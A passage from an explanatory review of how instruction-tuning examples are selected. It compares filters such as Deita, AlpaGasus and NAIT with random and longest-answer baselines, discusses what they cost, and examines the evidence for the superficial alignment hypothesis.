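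Liu and colleagues tested each scorer on two pools. The good pool had about 300,000 examples from datasets behind the strongest open assistants of the time. The poor pool had 100,000 from Alpaca, the Databricks set and two other collections. They selected 6,000 examples by each rule, trained the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on them and measured the result with MT-Bench:

| Selection rule | Good pool | Poor pool |
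|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| ChatGPT's single complexity scores, 50,000 candidates | 5.16 | 4.87 |
| Complexity scorer, 50,000 candidates | 5.73 | 5.29 |
| Complexity scorer, whole pool | 6.27 | 5.57 |
| Quality scorer, whole pool | 6.19 | 5.67 |
| Longest answers, whole pool | 5.94 | 5.65 |

With the same 50,000 candidates, the complexity scorer did better than single scores in both pools. But in the good pool it still did slightly worse than random choice, and beat it only when it could search all 300,000 examples. Much of the benefit of a cheap scorer may come from being able to score more examples. In the poor pool, picking the longest answers worked almost as well as the quality scorer. MT-Bench has so few questions that a gap of a tenth of a point means little.

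### The full Deita filter and its results

The full method, called Deita, multiplies each example's complexity score by its quality score and sorts the pool by the product. It then goes down the list, adding each example unless it is too similar to one already selected, and stops when it reaches the target number of examples. To measure similarity, Liu and colleagues represented each example as a vector of numbers taken from a language model and compared the vectors' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way.

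The threshold was 0.9. The paper calls the measured quantity a distance and keeps examples that fall below the threshold, but that rule would keep the duplicates. It makes sense only if the quantity is a similarity, so anyone reimplementing the method should check this step.

With 6,000 examples from the good pool, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 6.46 on MT-Bench, compared with 5.84 for a random 6,000. Liu and colleagues got their best supervised results with Mistral-7B, a newer base model. It scored 7.22 with 6,000 selected examples and 7.32 with 10,000, while 10,000 random examples gave only 5.89. These scores come from SFT alone, before they added a DPO stage.

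Training on around 3,000 selected examples matched training on the entire good pool. As the selection grew, performance rose for a while, then declined. Examples were added in descending order of score, so the curve reflects both increasing quantity and falling quality.

Other tests showed smaller gains. Four colleagues of the researchers compared answers to 100 of LIMA's test prompts without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the LLaMA model trained on selected data in 34% of cases and the one trained on random data in 23%, with no significant difference in the other 43%. On multiple-choice benchmarks, LLaMA-2-13B averaged 62.71 when trained on 10,000 selected examples and 61.32 when trained on random ones. The gain came almost entirely from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The MMLU score barely changed, and the scores on the other two tests fell.

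### A worked example with ten candidates

Suppose a team has ten candidate examples but can train on only four. In the invented scores below, accuracy represents the kind of score ChatGPT gave for AlpaGasus, and the next two columns represent the outputs of Deita's scorers.

| Candidate | Accuracy | Complexity | Quality | Complexity × quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Plan a week of nut-free dinners for a family | 4.5 | 4 | 5 | 20 |
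| B. Plan a week of nut-free dinners for a couple | 4.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 18 |
| C. Write a program to remove repeated lines from a file | 4.0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| D. The same program, ignoring capital letters | 4.0 | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| E. Explain vaccines to a ten-year-old | 4.5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| F. Summarise a long contract (the answer gets a date wrong) | 3.0 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| G. Compare two types of mortgage (correct but brief) | 4.0 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
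| H. Name the capital of France | 5.0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| I. Translate "good evening" into Spanish | 5.0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| J. Design a logo (no answer) | 2.0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

A and B have a similarity of 0.96, and C and D a similarity of 0.93. All other pairs are below 0.7.

Five candidates have an **accuracy of at least 4.5**: A, B, E, H and I. AlpaGasus doesn't limit the number of examples, so it would keep all five. To keep only four, the team could take H and I, which have the highest scores, and would then have to choose two of A, B and E at random. Two of the four examples would be trivial questions, and none would involve programming.

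**Highest product.** This rule selects A, B, C and D. They are all fairly demanding, but they cover only two tasks.

**Highest product without near-duplicates.** This is Deita's rule. It takes A, skips B because its similarity to A is 0.96, above the threshold of 0.9, takes C, skips D, and then takes E and F. The selection now covers four different tasks. However, F has a wrong date in its answer. It was selected because its high complexity score made up for its low quality score.

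The team can combine the methods by removing everything with an accuracy below 4.0 and then applying Deita's rule, which selects A, C, E and G. The similarity threshold also affects the selection. At 0.95 instead of 0.9, Deita's rule would skip B but accept D, selecting A, C, D and E. Before training, it helps to read some pairs just above and below the threshold to check whether they are duplicates.

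### Selecting examples that help with other examples

Complexity and quality scores don't measure what a model might learn from an example. Several filters from 2026 try to measure this more directly. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, Han and Huang (2026) select the examples that help a model most through in-context learning, in which a model does a task better after seeing an example of a similar task in its prompt.

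The method needs a measure of how difficult an answer is for the model. For a prompt *x* and its answer *y*, this is the ratio

$$D(y \mid x) = \frac{\text{PPL}(y \mid x)}{\text{PPL}(y)}$$

where PPL is perplexity. A ratio close to 1 means that seeing the prompt hardly helps the model predict the answer.

For each candidate *a*, the filter retrieves the examples closest to it in meaning, sorts them into groups, and takes the most complex example from each group, using Deita's complexity scorer. These examples form the test set *B*. The model then predicts their answers with and without the candidate in its prompt, and the candidate's score is

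$$\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} \frac{1-\cos(a,b)}{2}\,\big[D(y_b \mid x_b) - D(y_b \mid a, x_b)\big]$$

The bracketed term is the drop in difficulty, and the fraction before it gives more weight to test examples less similar to the candidate. Suppose the candidate lowers the difficulty of two test examples from 0.8 to 0.6 each. If their similarities to the candidate are 0.5 and 0.9, they contribute 0.05 and 0.01 before averaging. Finally, the filter goes down the ranked list and skips near-duplicates, as Deita does.

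Han and Huang fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on a selected 10% of each of two datasets. One was Alpaca with new answers from GPT-4, and the other was WizardLM, a collection of more complex instructions. GPT-4.1-mini compared each model's answers with those of a model trained on the full dataset. The models trained on 10% did better in all four cases, with wins exceeding losses by 17% to 31% of the prompts. Deita's filter, rerun on the same data, had a margin of 8% to 14%. However, selecting examples only for a high difficulty ratio gave 19% to 29%, so their more elaborate score added little.

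The gains over full-data training also depend on whether the scores are corrected for response length. On AlpacaEval, the selected data gave a higher raw win rate in all four cases, but in only two after applying the length correction developed by Dubois and colleagues. The paper reports identical full-data results for Llama and Mistral on the Alpaca data, so a copying error may affect one of these comparisons.

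In medicine, where factual knowledge matters more, selection had mixed results. Han and Huang trained Llama on a selected 30% of a set of medical questions and answers. Compared with training on the full set, its score rose from 44.22 to 46.03 on one medical exam but fell from 71.33 to 65.33 on the medical part of MMLU. Training on a random 30% gave much lower scores of 29.53 and 45.67.

The general experiments had no random sample for comparison, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the selection. Chen, Wu and colleagues included one. Their filter, NAIT, records which parts of a model's network become active on examples of a target skill, such as mathematics, and selects training examples that produce similar activity. LLaMA-2-7B averaged 37.20 over nine benchmarks when trained on 10% of the GPT-4 version of Alpaca, compared with 36.03 when trained on the full dataset, a relative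 improvement of 3.24%. The target examples came from the same sources as some of the tests, which helps the filter.

When the experiment was repeated with four other base models, including LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, NAIT did better than full-data training on each, but so did training on a random 10% of the data. The random sample accounted for between a third and a half of NAIT's improvement, so training on everything is an easy baseline to beat for this dataset. Other studies, covered in the next section, found filters that do no better than random choice.

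### Selecting for a stated purpose

The best filter may depend on the task. A team might want moderately difficult problems for mathematics but rare facts for medicine. *Agentic Instruction Data Selection* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces DataMaster, a system that chooses the criteria from a plain-language request, such as one for medical questions and answers. Its four agents, based on a language model, work in sequence to identify the relevant subject, write filtering rules after inspecting the data, score how much the target model could learn from each example, and grade the remaining examples against criteria written for the task.

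DataMaster selected 10,000 examples from each of six pools in mathematics, medicine and programming, and the researchers trained three models on each selection. Models trained on its selections beat those trained on randomly chosen examples in all 18 cases, by 3.5 to 9.9 points, and beat those trained on the full pool in 12. In one of the losses, Llama-3.1-8B scored 64.97 when trained on the selection from a medical pool of 410,000 examples and 67.27 when trained on the full pool. Each selection cost about $4 in model fees. Claude Code, a general coding agent, did better than DataMaster in four of the 18 cases when asked to build a filter, so a team may not need a specialised system. These benchmarks measure particular skills, so the results may not carry over to an assistant's open-ended answers.

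### Selecting whole conversations

Most filters score one question and answer at a time. A conversation made up of reasonable answers can still be a bad example if it drifts off the subject or ends in a long exchange of pleasantries. *Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning* (Li, Zhang and Ye, 2026) therefore scores whole conversations, in two stages.

The first stage uses only the user's messages. It averages their vectors for each conversation and sorts the conversations into 1,000 groups. It then keeps half of each group, favouring conversations that are typical of the group but unlike those already chosen. Working group by group prevents the most common requests from crowding out rare ones.

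In the second stage, a small language model checks whether each answer has the right form, for example whether a request for troubleshooting help gets a list of steps. The filter drops conversations whose answers do poorly on this check on average. The model also lists the people, places, products and other entities in each answer. An answer's entity score is the share of these entities that the user has mentioned plus the share that no earlier answer has mentioned. For example, if an answer names four entities, of which two appear in the user's messages and three haven't appeared in earlier answers, it scores 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25. The filter then takes the conversations with the highest average entity score from each group, in proportion to the group's size.

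Li and colleagues used this method to choose 10,000 of 54,456 conversations from Baize, a collection that ChatGPT produced by talking to itself. They fine-tuned two models and had GPT-4o grade the results on a scale of ten:

| Model and test | No further training | All conversations | Random 10,000 | Selected 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MT-Eval | 8.04 | 8.09 | 8.00 | 8.16 |
| Llama 3 8B, ConsistentChat | 8.11 | 8.42 | 8.46 | 8.52 |
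| Llama 3 8B, TopDial | 7.12 | 6.61 | 6.58 | 7.12 |
| Qwen3 8B, MT-Eval | 7.81 | 7.90 | 7.96 | 8.16 |
| Qwen3 8B, ConsistentChat | 6.68 | 8.28 | 8.31 | 8.44 |
| Qwen3 8B, TopDial | 7.71 | 7.14 | 7.15 | 7.32 |

The selected conversations gave better results than the full set in every row, though usually by less than 0.3 points. After the tenth turn, the method's answers also matched the entities in the reference answers slightly better than those of the other filters.

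Both models were already assistants before this training, so the experiment does not show how well the selected conversations would work on a base model. On TopDial, a set of conversations in which the assistant steers towards a goal, training on the selected data left Llama's score unchanged and lowered Qwen's from 7.71 to 7.32. When a model already handles conversation well, a team should include the original model in its comparison, because even the best of several filtered datasets may make the model worse.

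## Testing the filter against random choice and long answers

A model trained on filtered data can beat one trained on the full pool even if the filter selects no better than chance. The NAIT experiments showed that training on a random 10% of Alpaca can beat training on all of it. A team has to rule out other explanations before crediting the filter with a gain.

### Four controls

- **A random subset of the same size, drawn several times.** This rules out a gain that comes from training on fewer examples, or from luck. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, drew 10,000 examples five times from one pool, and the average benchmark score of the resulting Llama3-8B models ranged from 51.64 to 54.01. A filter that beats a single draw by two points may owe its win to a bad draw.
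- **The longest answers.** If choosing by length works as well as the filter, the filter may just be an expensive way to measure length.
- **Equal numbers of training tokens.** A thousand long answers contain more text than a thousand short ones, so a model that trains on them gets more practice. Matching the tokens removes this advantage.
- **A judge corrected for length.** This reduces the advantage that a model gets just from writing more.

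When a pool mixes sources of very different sizes, a filter should be compared with the stronger of two random baselines, one drawn from the whole pool and one drawn equally from each source. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) selected 326,000 examples from a pool dominated by two datasets. Drawing at random from the whole pool gave an average score of 44.5 over seven tests, while drawing equally from each source gave 47.5.

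The length correction isn't perfect either. In tests by Dubois and colleagues, Claude 2.1 had a corrected win rate of 18.2% when told to be concise and 30.3% when told to give detail. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reported corrected win rates between 23% and 29% for another model when only the requested length changed. So a lead of a few points can still come from length. None of the studies below uses all four controls.

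### Random choice from very large pools

Xia and colleagues tested six filters on two pools. OpenHermes 2.5 has about a million examples from 16 sources, and the English part of WildChat has about 440,000 conversations between real users and ChatGPT. The filters relied on a model's probabilities, gradients or internal representations, or on how well the text compresses. The researchers left out AlpaGasus and Deita because they considered scoring by a stronger model too expensive at this scale.

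Each filter picked 10,000 examples. The scores below are averages over tests of reasoning, mathematics, programming, knowledge and following exact instructions:

| Base model and pool | Five random draws | Six filters | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, OpenHermes | 51.64 to 54.01 | 47.59 to 53.45 | 57.17 |
| Llama3-8B, WildChat | 52.79 to 54.35 | 51.15 to 54.59 | 54.58 |
| Qwen2-7B, OpenHermes | 57.04 to 59.26 | 54.02 to 59.58 | 59.73 |
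| Qwen2-7B, WildChat | 58.52 to 59.55 | 53.81 to 60.50 | 61.65 |

Of the 24 filtered models, five scored above the best random draw and ten scored below the worst. No filter was significantly better than random choice, with p-values of at least 0.30 against the usual threshold of 0.05. That test is weak because it pools benchmarks with scores from about 30 to 80, so it would be unlikely to detect a gain of a point or two. The ranges in the table are better evidence, and they give little reason to use any of these filters. However, the study used no model judge, so it provides limited evidence about open-ended answers.

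The filters had done better on the smaller datasets in their original papers. Ivison and colleagues tested the effect of pool size by having filters select 10,000 examples from 200,000 candidates and then from 5.8 million. With the larger pool, the average score for the difficulty-ratio filter described in the previous section fell from 38.7 to 35.8, while the score for balanced random choice fell from 42.2 to 41.1. A larger pool contains more extreme examples, which is a problem if the examples a filter ranks highest are odd rather than useful.

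A filter called RDS+ improved from 46.4 to 50.5 with the larger pool. It represents each candidate by the internal state of the model that will be trained, and picks the candidates most similar to examples of the target task. This helps if the examples are well chosen. With a newer model and pool, and a set of difficult user requests as the target, RDS+ averaged 67.3, compared with 74.7 for balanced random choice.

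### Results that change with the dataset and the test

Diddee and Ippolito (2024) did include AlpaGasus and Deita in *Chasing Random*. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on selections from four datasets: Alpaca, FLAN (a collection of conventional language tasks), the 15,000 examples by Databricks employees, and a collection of machine-rewritten instructions. For each dataset, they compared several selection sizes and drew random subsets with three seeds.

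On AlpacaEval, with the correction for length, only Deita's selections consistently beat random ones, and their lead shrank by nearly 15% when the selection grew from 5,000 to 10,000 examples. Other filters changed rank. On the Databricks data, choosing by difficulty ratio was the best method with 5,000 examples and the worst with 10,000. A small trial could therefore lead a team to pick the wrong filter for its full run.

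The ranking also depended on the test. Win rates on AlpacaEval had little relation to accuracy on IFEval, a benchmark that checks whether answers obey exact instructions, and with larger selections the two tended to move in opposite directions. Similarly, Han and Huang found in 2026 that the difficulty ratio beat Deita on AlpacaEval but did worse on difficult reasoning tasks. In an extreme case from Ivison and colleagues, using the difficulty ratio to select 326,000 examples raised the AlpacaEval score to 57.4, against 43.2 for balanced random choice, but reduced a reading-comprehension score from 87.9 to 17.0.

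Diddee and Ippolito also drew random examples from the data that no filter had selected. Models trained on these leftovers did worse than the others in most tests. The filters can apparently recognise some good examples, but an ordinary random sample already contains enough of them.

### Coverage as an explanation

Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, compared five difficulty scores with random choice on three sets of multiple-choice questions, using Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. The scores included perplexity and how much a model's confidence in the right answer varied during training. Random choice was competitive at every selection size from 1% to 75%, and was often the best method.

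Their explanation is that difficult examples tend to resemble one another, so a set of them leaves out much of the task. To measure this, they grouped the training examples by the model's internal representation of each one. They then compared the share of the full dataset in each group, *P*, with the share of the selected subset, *Q*, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j P_j \log\frac{P_j}{M_j} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j Q_j \log\frac{Q_j}{M_j}, \qquad M_j = \frac{P_j + Q_j}{2}$$

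The divergence is zero when each group's share of the subset matches its share of the full dataset. If a dataset has two groups of equal size, a subset split 60 to 40 has a divergence of about 0.005, and a subset taken entirely from one group has about 0.22. Random subsets always had the lowest divergence. Across selection methods and sizes, the rank correlation between divergence and accuracy ranged from −0.71 to −0.90.

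Some of that correlation may come from size alone, since a larger subset resembles the full dataset more closely and also gives the model more to learn from. The results were weaker when the researchers tested the idea directly. They divided the data into as many groups as they wanted examples and took one example from each. On the multiple-choice questions, this did about as well as random choice. On a 50,000-example sample of the more varied Tülu 3 data, it beat random choice in 11 of 15 comparisons, tied in one and lost in three.

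Xia and colleagues found something similar when they took the highest-scoring examples from each group. This improved six of eight results, one of them by nearly five points, but none rose above the best random draw. In Shen (2024), *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, a selection of 1,000 Alpaca examples with equal numbers from 100 groups lost to a random selection, with losses exceeding wins by 11% of the prompts. Poor coverage probably explains why many filters fail, but selecting for coverage does not reliably produce a better filter.

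### The longest answers

*Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest answers. For comparison, it trained another model on the 1,000 examples with the highest ChatGPT scores, which is AlpaGasus's method with a smaller selection. Two model judges, GPT-4 and PaLM-2, preferred the model trained on the longest answers. That model also beat one trained on LIMA's examples, winning 46.3% of comparisons and losing 28.3%. Most of the longest answers had a ChatGPT score of only 3.5, so AlpaGasus would have thrown them out.

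The judges may have been rewarding length. To test this, the researchers forced the other models to write longer answers, and in another test used prompts to bring the lengths close together. The judges still preferred the model trained on long answers. People told to ignore length chose its answers over those of a model trained on all of Alpaca in 71% of 425 judgements, though the human comparison didn't include AlpaGasus. Length also can't be the whole explanation because LIMA's training answers are more than twice as long as the ones used to train this model.

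The advantage over AlpaGasus is less clear on AlpacaEval. These are win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, without the length correction:

| Base model and pool | 1,000 longest | 1,000 with the highest ChatGPT scores | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 3.16% | 2.69% | 2.74% |
| Llama-2-7B, WizardLM | 4.09% | 4.32% | 3.44% |
| Llama-2-13B, Alpaca | 4.80% | 4.87% | 3.90% |
| Mistral-7B, Alpaca | 7.13% | 4.91% | 3.42% |

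Half a percentage point is about four of the 805 prompts, so only the Mistral result clearly favours long answers. Diddee and Ippolito, who did use the correction, found that the longest answers did not consistently beat random choice. Having ChatGPT rewrite the training answers made more difference than selecting them. It raised the win rate of Llama-2-7B trained on the 1,000 longest Alpaca examples from 3.16% to 6.00%, without making the model's own answers longer.

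On tests without a judge, whether choosing long examples helps depends on the base model. Xia and colleagues grouped the examples in each pool and took the longest from each group. Llama3-8B scored 56.23 when trained on the examples chosen this way from OpenHermes and 55.51 on those from WildChat, higher than with any filter or random draw. Qwen2-7B, the stronger of the two models, did not benefit.

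Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Shen matched the number of training tokens. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, did. They ranked examples by one measure at a time and cut each ranking into three parts with about the same number of tokens. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, both base models, on each part. The four measures were:

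- total length
- the length of the answer divided by the length of the prompt
- how rare the answer's words are
- how similar the answer is in meaning to the prompt.

The ratio of answer length to prompt length was the most reliable measure. It ranks examples in the same order as the answer's share of the text. In both datasets, examples with a high ratio gave the lowest perplexity on held-out data, while total length was a poor guide. Similarity in meaning also looked useful, but much of its effect came from overlap with the ratio. Removing the examples with the highest ratios from one dataset changed the results for similarity a good deal, while removing those with the highest similarity hardly affected the results for the ratio.

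This might happen because the researchers matched all tokens, including those in the prompts, while the model learns mainly from predicting the answer. If answers make up 80% of one set and 20% of another, 100,000 tokens from each contain 80,000 and 20,000 answer tokens respectively. The ratio may therefore measure the amount of training more than the quality of the examples. This is still useful to know for a team paying by the token. The evidence is also preliminary, because each model was trained once, on a tenth of the data, and the judges' scores for the different parts mostly overlapped.

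### Poor pools and small selections

Supporters of filtering can reply that these tests are unfair because a filter should help most when the pool is poor or the selection is small. A good pool contains little to remove, and a large selection will include enough good examples without a filter.

Most of the evidence suggests that filtering helps more when the pool is poor. With 50,000 candidates in each pool, Deita's complexity scorer beat random choice in the poor pool but not in the good one. Xia and colleagues describe WildChat as the noisier of their pools, and four of 12 filtered models beat the best random draw there, compared with one of 12 on OpenHermes. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) also reports its largest gains on a noisy pool, where 10,000 selected examples beat the whole pool by 4.89 points with one model and 3.29 with another. A random subset might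 have produced part of that gain too.

A pool can also be poor because it doesn't fit the task. *Filter-then-Weight* (2026) found that training on a selected 5% of the data usually beat training on all of it, except when the pool was general and the test measured general knowledge. In *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025), the gain over random choice was small when the pool and the target examples came from the same dataset.

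The evidence on small selections is mixed. *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025) found that random subsets of 1% to 15% of Alpaca always did worse than the full dataset, while its own selections did better. *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports much the same for subsets of 5% to 15%. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes performance rising with the best examples, falling as worse ones are added, and rising again once there is enough data. This suggests that quality matters most at the start and quantity later. In pretraining, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that the unfiltered pool went from worst to best as computing power increased.

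In Shen's results, by contrast, the filter's advantage grew with the number of examples. A filter based on ChatGPT's scores, like AlpaGasus, beat random choice on Alpaca by a margin of 10% of the prompts with 1,000 examples and 16% with 9,000. On the Databricks data, it lost by 2% with 1,000 examples and won by 16% with 3,000. A bad filter can also do severe damage when the selection is small. When Pandia and colleagues trained on the 1% of their Tülu 3 sample whose confidence scores varied most, the model scored 7.5 on difficult reasoning tasks, while a random 1% gave 47.4. A small selection has fewer good examples to make up for bad ones, so the choice of filter matters more.

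### When a filter is worth its cost

The price of a filter depends mainly on the size of the pool, because it has to score examples it will then discard. Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, write the total cost of choosing and training on *k* examples from a pool *D* as

$$C(k) = c\,k + \sum_{x \in D} C_v(x)$$

where *c* is the cost of training on one example and $C_v(x)$ the cost of scoring candidate *x*. Diddee and Ippolito put prices on this for LLaMA-7B. The filter columns don't include training on the selected examples:

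| Pool | AlpaGasus | Deita | Difficulty ratio | Training on the whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databricks, 15,000 examples | $4 | $10 | $32 | $5 |
| Alpaca, 52,000 | $13 | $34 | $111 | $16 |
| FLAN sample, 88,000 | $21 | $57 | $188 | $29 |
| Rewritten instructions, 196,000 | $50 | $130 | $427 | $216 |

For the three smaller pools, training on everything is cheaper than running Deita. AlpaGasus costs less here, but only with an old, cheap ChatGPT model as the scorer.

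For large pools, a fair test compares the filter with a bigger random sample, because scoring uses computation that could go to training. Suppose a model reads every example once to score it, then trains on the chosen ones for two passes. Training on an example takes about three times as much computation as reading it, so scoring 5.8 million examples takes as much computation as training on nearly a million more random ones. In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, RDS+ made up for this extra computation only when it selected about 326,000 examples or more. With that many, it matched training on the whole pool.

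Using a smaller model to score the data takes less compute. After training more than 600 models, Yin and Rush concluded that perplexity filters are worth the compute only when the model to be trained is about five times as large as the scoring model, and gradient filters when it is about ten times as large. Word matching or a small embedding model usually made better use of the compute. *Follow the Features* (2026) reports that a filter using a 270-million-parameter model did 40% better than random choice, and 7% worse than the same filter with a 12-billion-parameter model. A team can also reduce the scoring compute per training run by using the same scores for several runs.

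A team should pay for a filter only if the filtered set beats a random sample with the same total cost, filtering included, or the whole pool if the team can afford it. The filter's lead should be larger than the spread between three to five random draws, and the filtered set should also beat a set of the longest answers with the same number of answer tokens. These gains should appear both with a length-corrected judge and on tests of the skills the assistant needs. Because rankings change with the pool and the selection size, the team has to run this comparison on its own data, at the size it plans to use. If that costs too much, it can delete empty and plainly broken answers, sample at random from what remains in each source, and spend the savings on more examples.

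## What a few thousand examples can and cannot teach

Zhou and colleagues tried only a thousand examples because of their superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that later training only shows it which of the formats it has already met to use in its answers to people. If this is right, fine-tuning would mostly make the model settle on one of the kinds of text it can already write, and it would have little to learn from more examples.

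The hypothesis combines three claims:

- **Knowledge.** The facts a model can state come from pretraining, and fine-tuning adds few new ones.
- **Ability.** Skills such as arithmetic and programming also come from pretraining.
- **Style.** Fine-tuning mainly changes the form of the answers, so a small dataset is enough.

LIMA mainly tested the claim about style, because people judged its answers to open-ended requests against other models' answers. The other two claims could be false even if a thousand examples are enough for a good conversational assistant.

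### Few examples, few parameters or just a prompt

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence for the hypothesis into three kinds. LIMA belongs to the kind it calls the data view, in which few examples are enough.

Fine-tuning can also work while training very few parameters. LoRA, a popular method, leaves the original model unchanged and trains small added matrices, which have less than 1% as many parameters as the model. This is weaker evidence than it seems that fine-tuning adds little new information. For a model with 7 billion parameters, 1% is 70 million numbers, which take up about 140 megabytes, while the text of LIMA's examples takes up roughly 3 megabytes.

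The most direct evidence comes from changing only the prompt. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) first compared Llama-2-7B with the official assistant that Meta built from it using SFT and RLHF. The researchers had the assistant answer 1,000 requests. For each token, they gave the base model the request and the answer so far, then checked how it ranked the assistant's next token. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the larger differences involved words such as "However" and "sorry", or the number at the start of a list. The differences also shrank further into the answer.

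This fits the claim about style, but the comparison favored the base model because the assistant had written all the preceding text. A few different tokens can also matter a lot if they begin a different approach to solving a problem.

Lin and colleagues then wrote a prompt called URIAL, which contains rules for an assistant and three questions with carefully styled answers. With this prompt, the base models Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B matched or beat their official assistant versions on the researchers' own test set.

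The result did not hold for most other models. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested URIAL on nine base models with MT-Bench, including the base version of GPT-4. Four of the results show the pattern:

| Model | First question, URIAL | First question, official assistant | Follow-up, URIAL | Follow-up, official assistant |
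|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL beat the official assistant on first questions with only two of the nine models, Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, both of which were in the original study. It lost on follow-up questions with all nine. Adding a second turn to the examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the official assistant's.

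Part of URIAL's success came from how the model picked its tokens. Lin and colleagues had the model always take the most probable token, with a penalty for repetition. With these settings and no examples, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.52 on first questions, compared with 6.99 with URIAL. The official assistant did about equally well whether or not it sampled at random, so fine-tuning also makes good answers less dependent on these settings.

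Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting with fine-tuning on the same examples, using as few as 3 and as many as 4,000 at a time. With high-quality examples, the two methods scored almost the same on first questions, but fine-tuning was clearly better on follow-ups. A team can therefore use a prompt like URIAL to test a base model before any fine-tuning, but the prompt probably won't replace fine-tuning for conversations.

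### Training on answers without their instructions

Removing the questions from the prompt had surprisingly little effect. When Zhao and colleagues kept only the three answers, Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.83 on first questions, compared with 6.95 for the full prompt and 6.25 for no examples. Keeping the questions and removing the answers lowered the score to 4.48.

An and Kim (2024), in *Response Tuning*, tried the same thing with fine-tuning. They deleted the instructions from ordinary instruction datasets and trained the model on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, followed by the answer. At test time, the model received requests in the usual chat template.

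Models fine-tuned only on answers, with the instructions deleted, still responded to requests. Averaged over three training datasets, people found 84% of the answers from Gemma-2-2B acceptable and 90% of those from the larger Gemma-2-9B. Against models trained on both instructions and answers, their length-corrected AlpacaEval win rates were 38% and 40%, with GPT-4 as the judge. This is good evidence that base models already connect requests with suitable answers, and that fine-tuning mainly has to teach them what an assistant's answer looks like. However, answers often repeat part of the request, so deleting the instructions doesn't remove all information about them.

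Leaving out the instructions may reduce a model's ability, although An and Kim see no significant loss. In their tests, Llama-3.1-8B solved 51.0% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, after training on Alpaca's instruction-answer pairs and 43.6% after training on the answers alone. Its MMLU score was 59.8 with the pairs and 56.9 with the answers alone. The gaps were much smaller with Gemma-2-9B, so a stronger base model may depend less on seeing the pairs.

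### Skills that improve with more data

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, object that evidence from chat says little about ability. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on increasing amounts of data for mathematics, programming, following exact instructions, and questions that need several steps of reasoning. Scores kept rising with the number of examples *D*, roughly according to a power law:

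$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

Here *P* is the score and *b* is a constant fitted to each model and task. If *b* were 5, doubling the data would multiply the score by about 1.15, for example from 40% to 46%. Each further gain takes more data, but the score keeps improving past a thousand examples.

To see what was improving, the researchers had GPT-4o classify the errors Llama-3-8B made after training on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full set. Training on 100 examples fixed most of the formatting errors, while reasoning errors kept falling as the researchers added data.

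They also trained the same base model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 GSM8K problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems, and the GSM8K version solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's judging instructions, it preferred the LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K version 0.24% of the time.

These results are evidence against the idea that a small dataset is enough for any task. They are less decisive about where ability comes from, because a model that solves more problems after training on 7,500 examples may have learned new mathematics or become more reliable at using mathematics it had already learned. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for both possibilities.

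### The length of the shortest program

Part of the disagreement comes from words like "knowledge" and "capabilities", which Zhou and colleagues did not define. Vergara-Browne and colleagues replace them with a quantity called task complexity, which measures how much information a model needs before it can do a task well. For a task *T*, a target score $\delta$ and a model with parameters $\theta$, it is

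$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\,\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\,\}$$

This is the length in bits of the shortest program *P* that reaches the target score when it has access to the model. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many useful tasks need a long program without the model but only a short one with it.

Nobody can compute the shortest program in general, but any program that reaches the target gives an upper limit on its length. The researchers wrote programs of three types, matching the three kinds of evidence:

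- a script with a compressed prompt
- a script that fine-tunes the model on compressed examples
- a script that loads trained LoRA parameters.

They did not count the model or standard software libraries towards the length.

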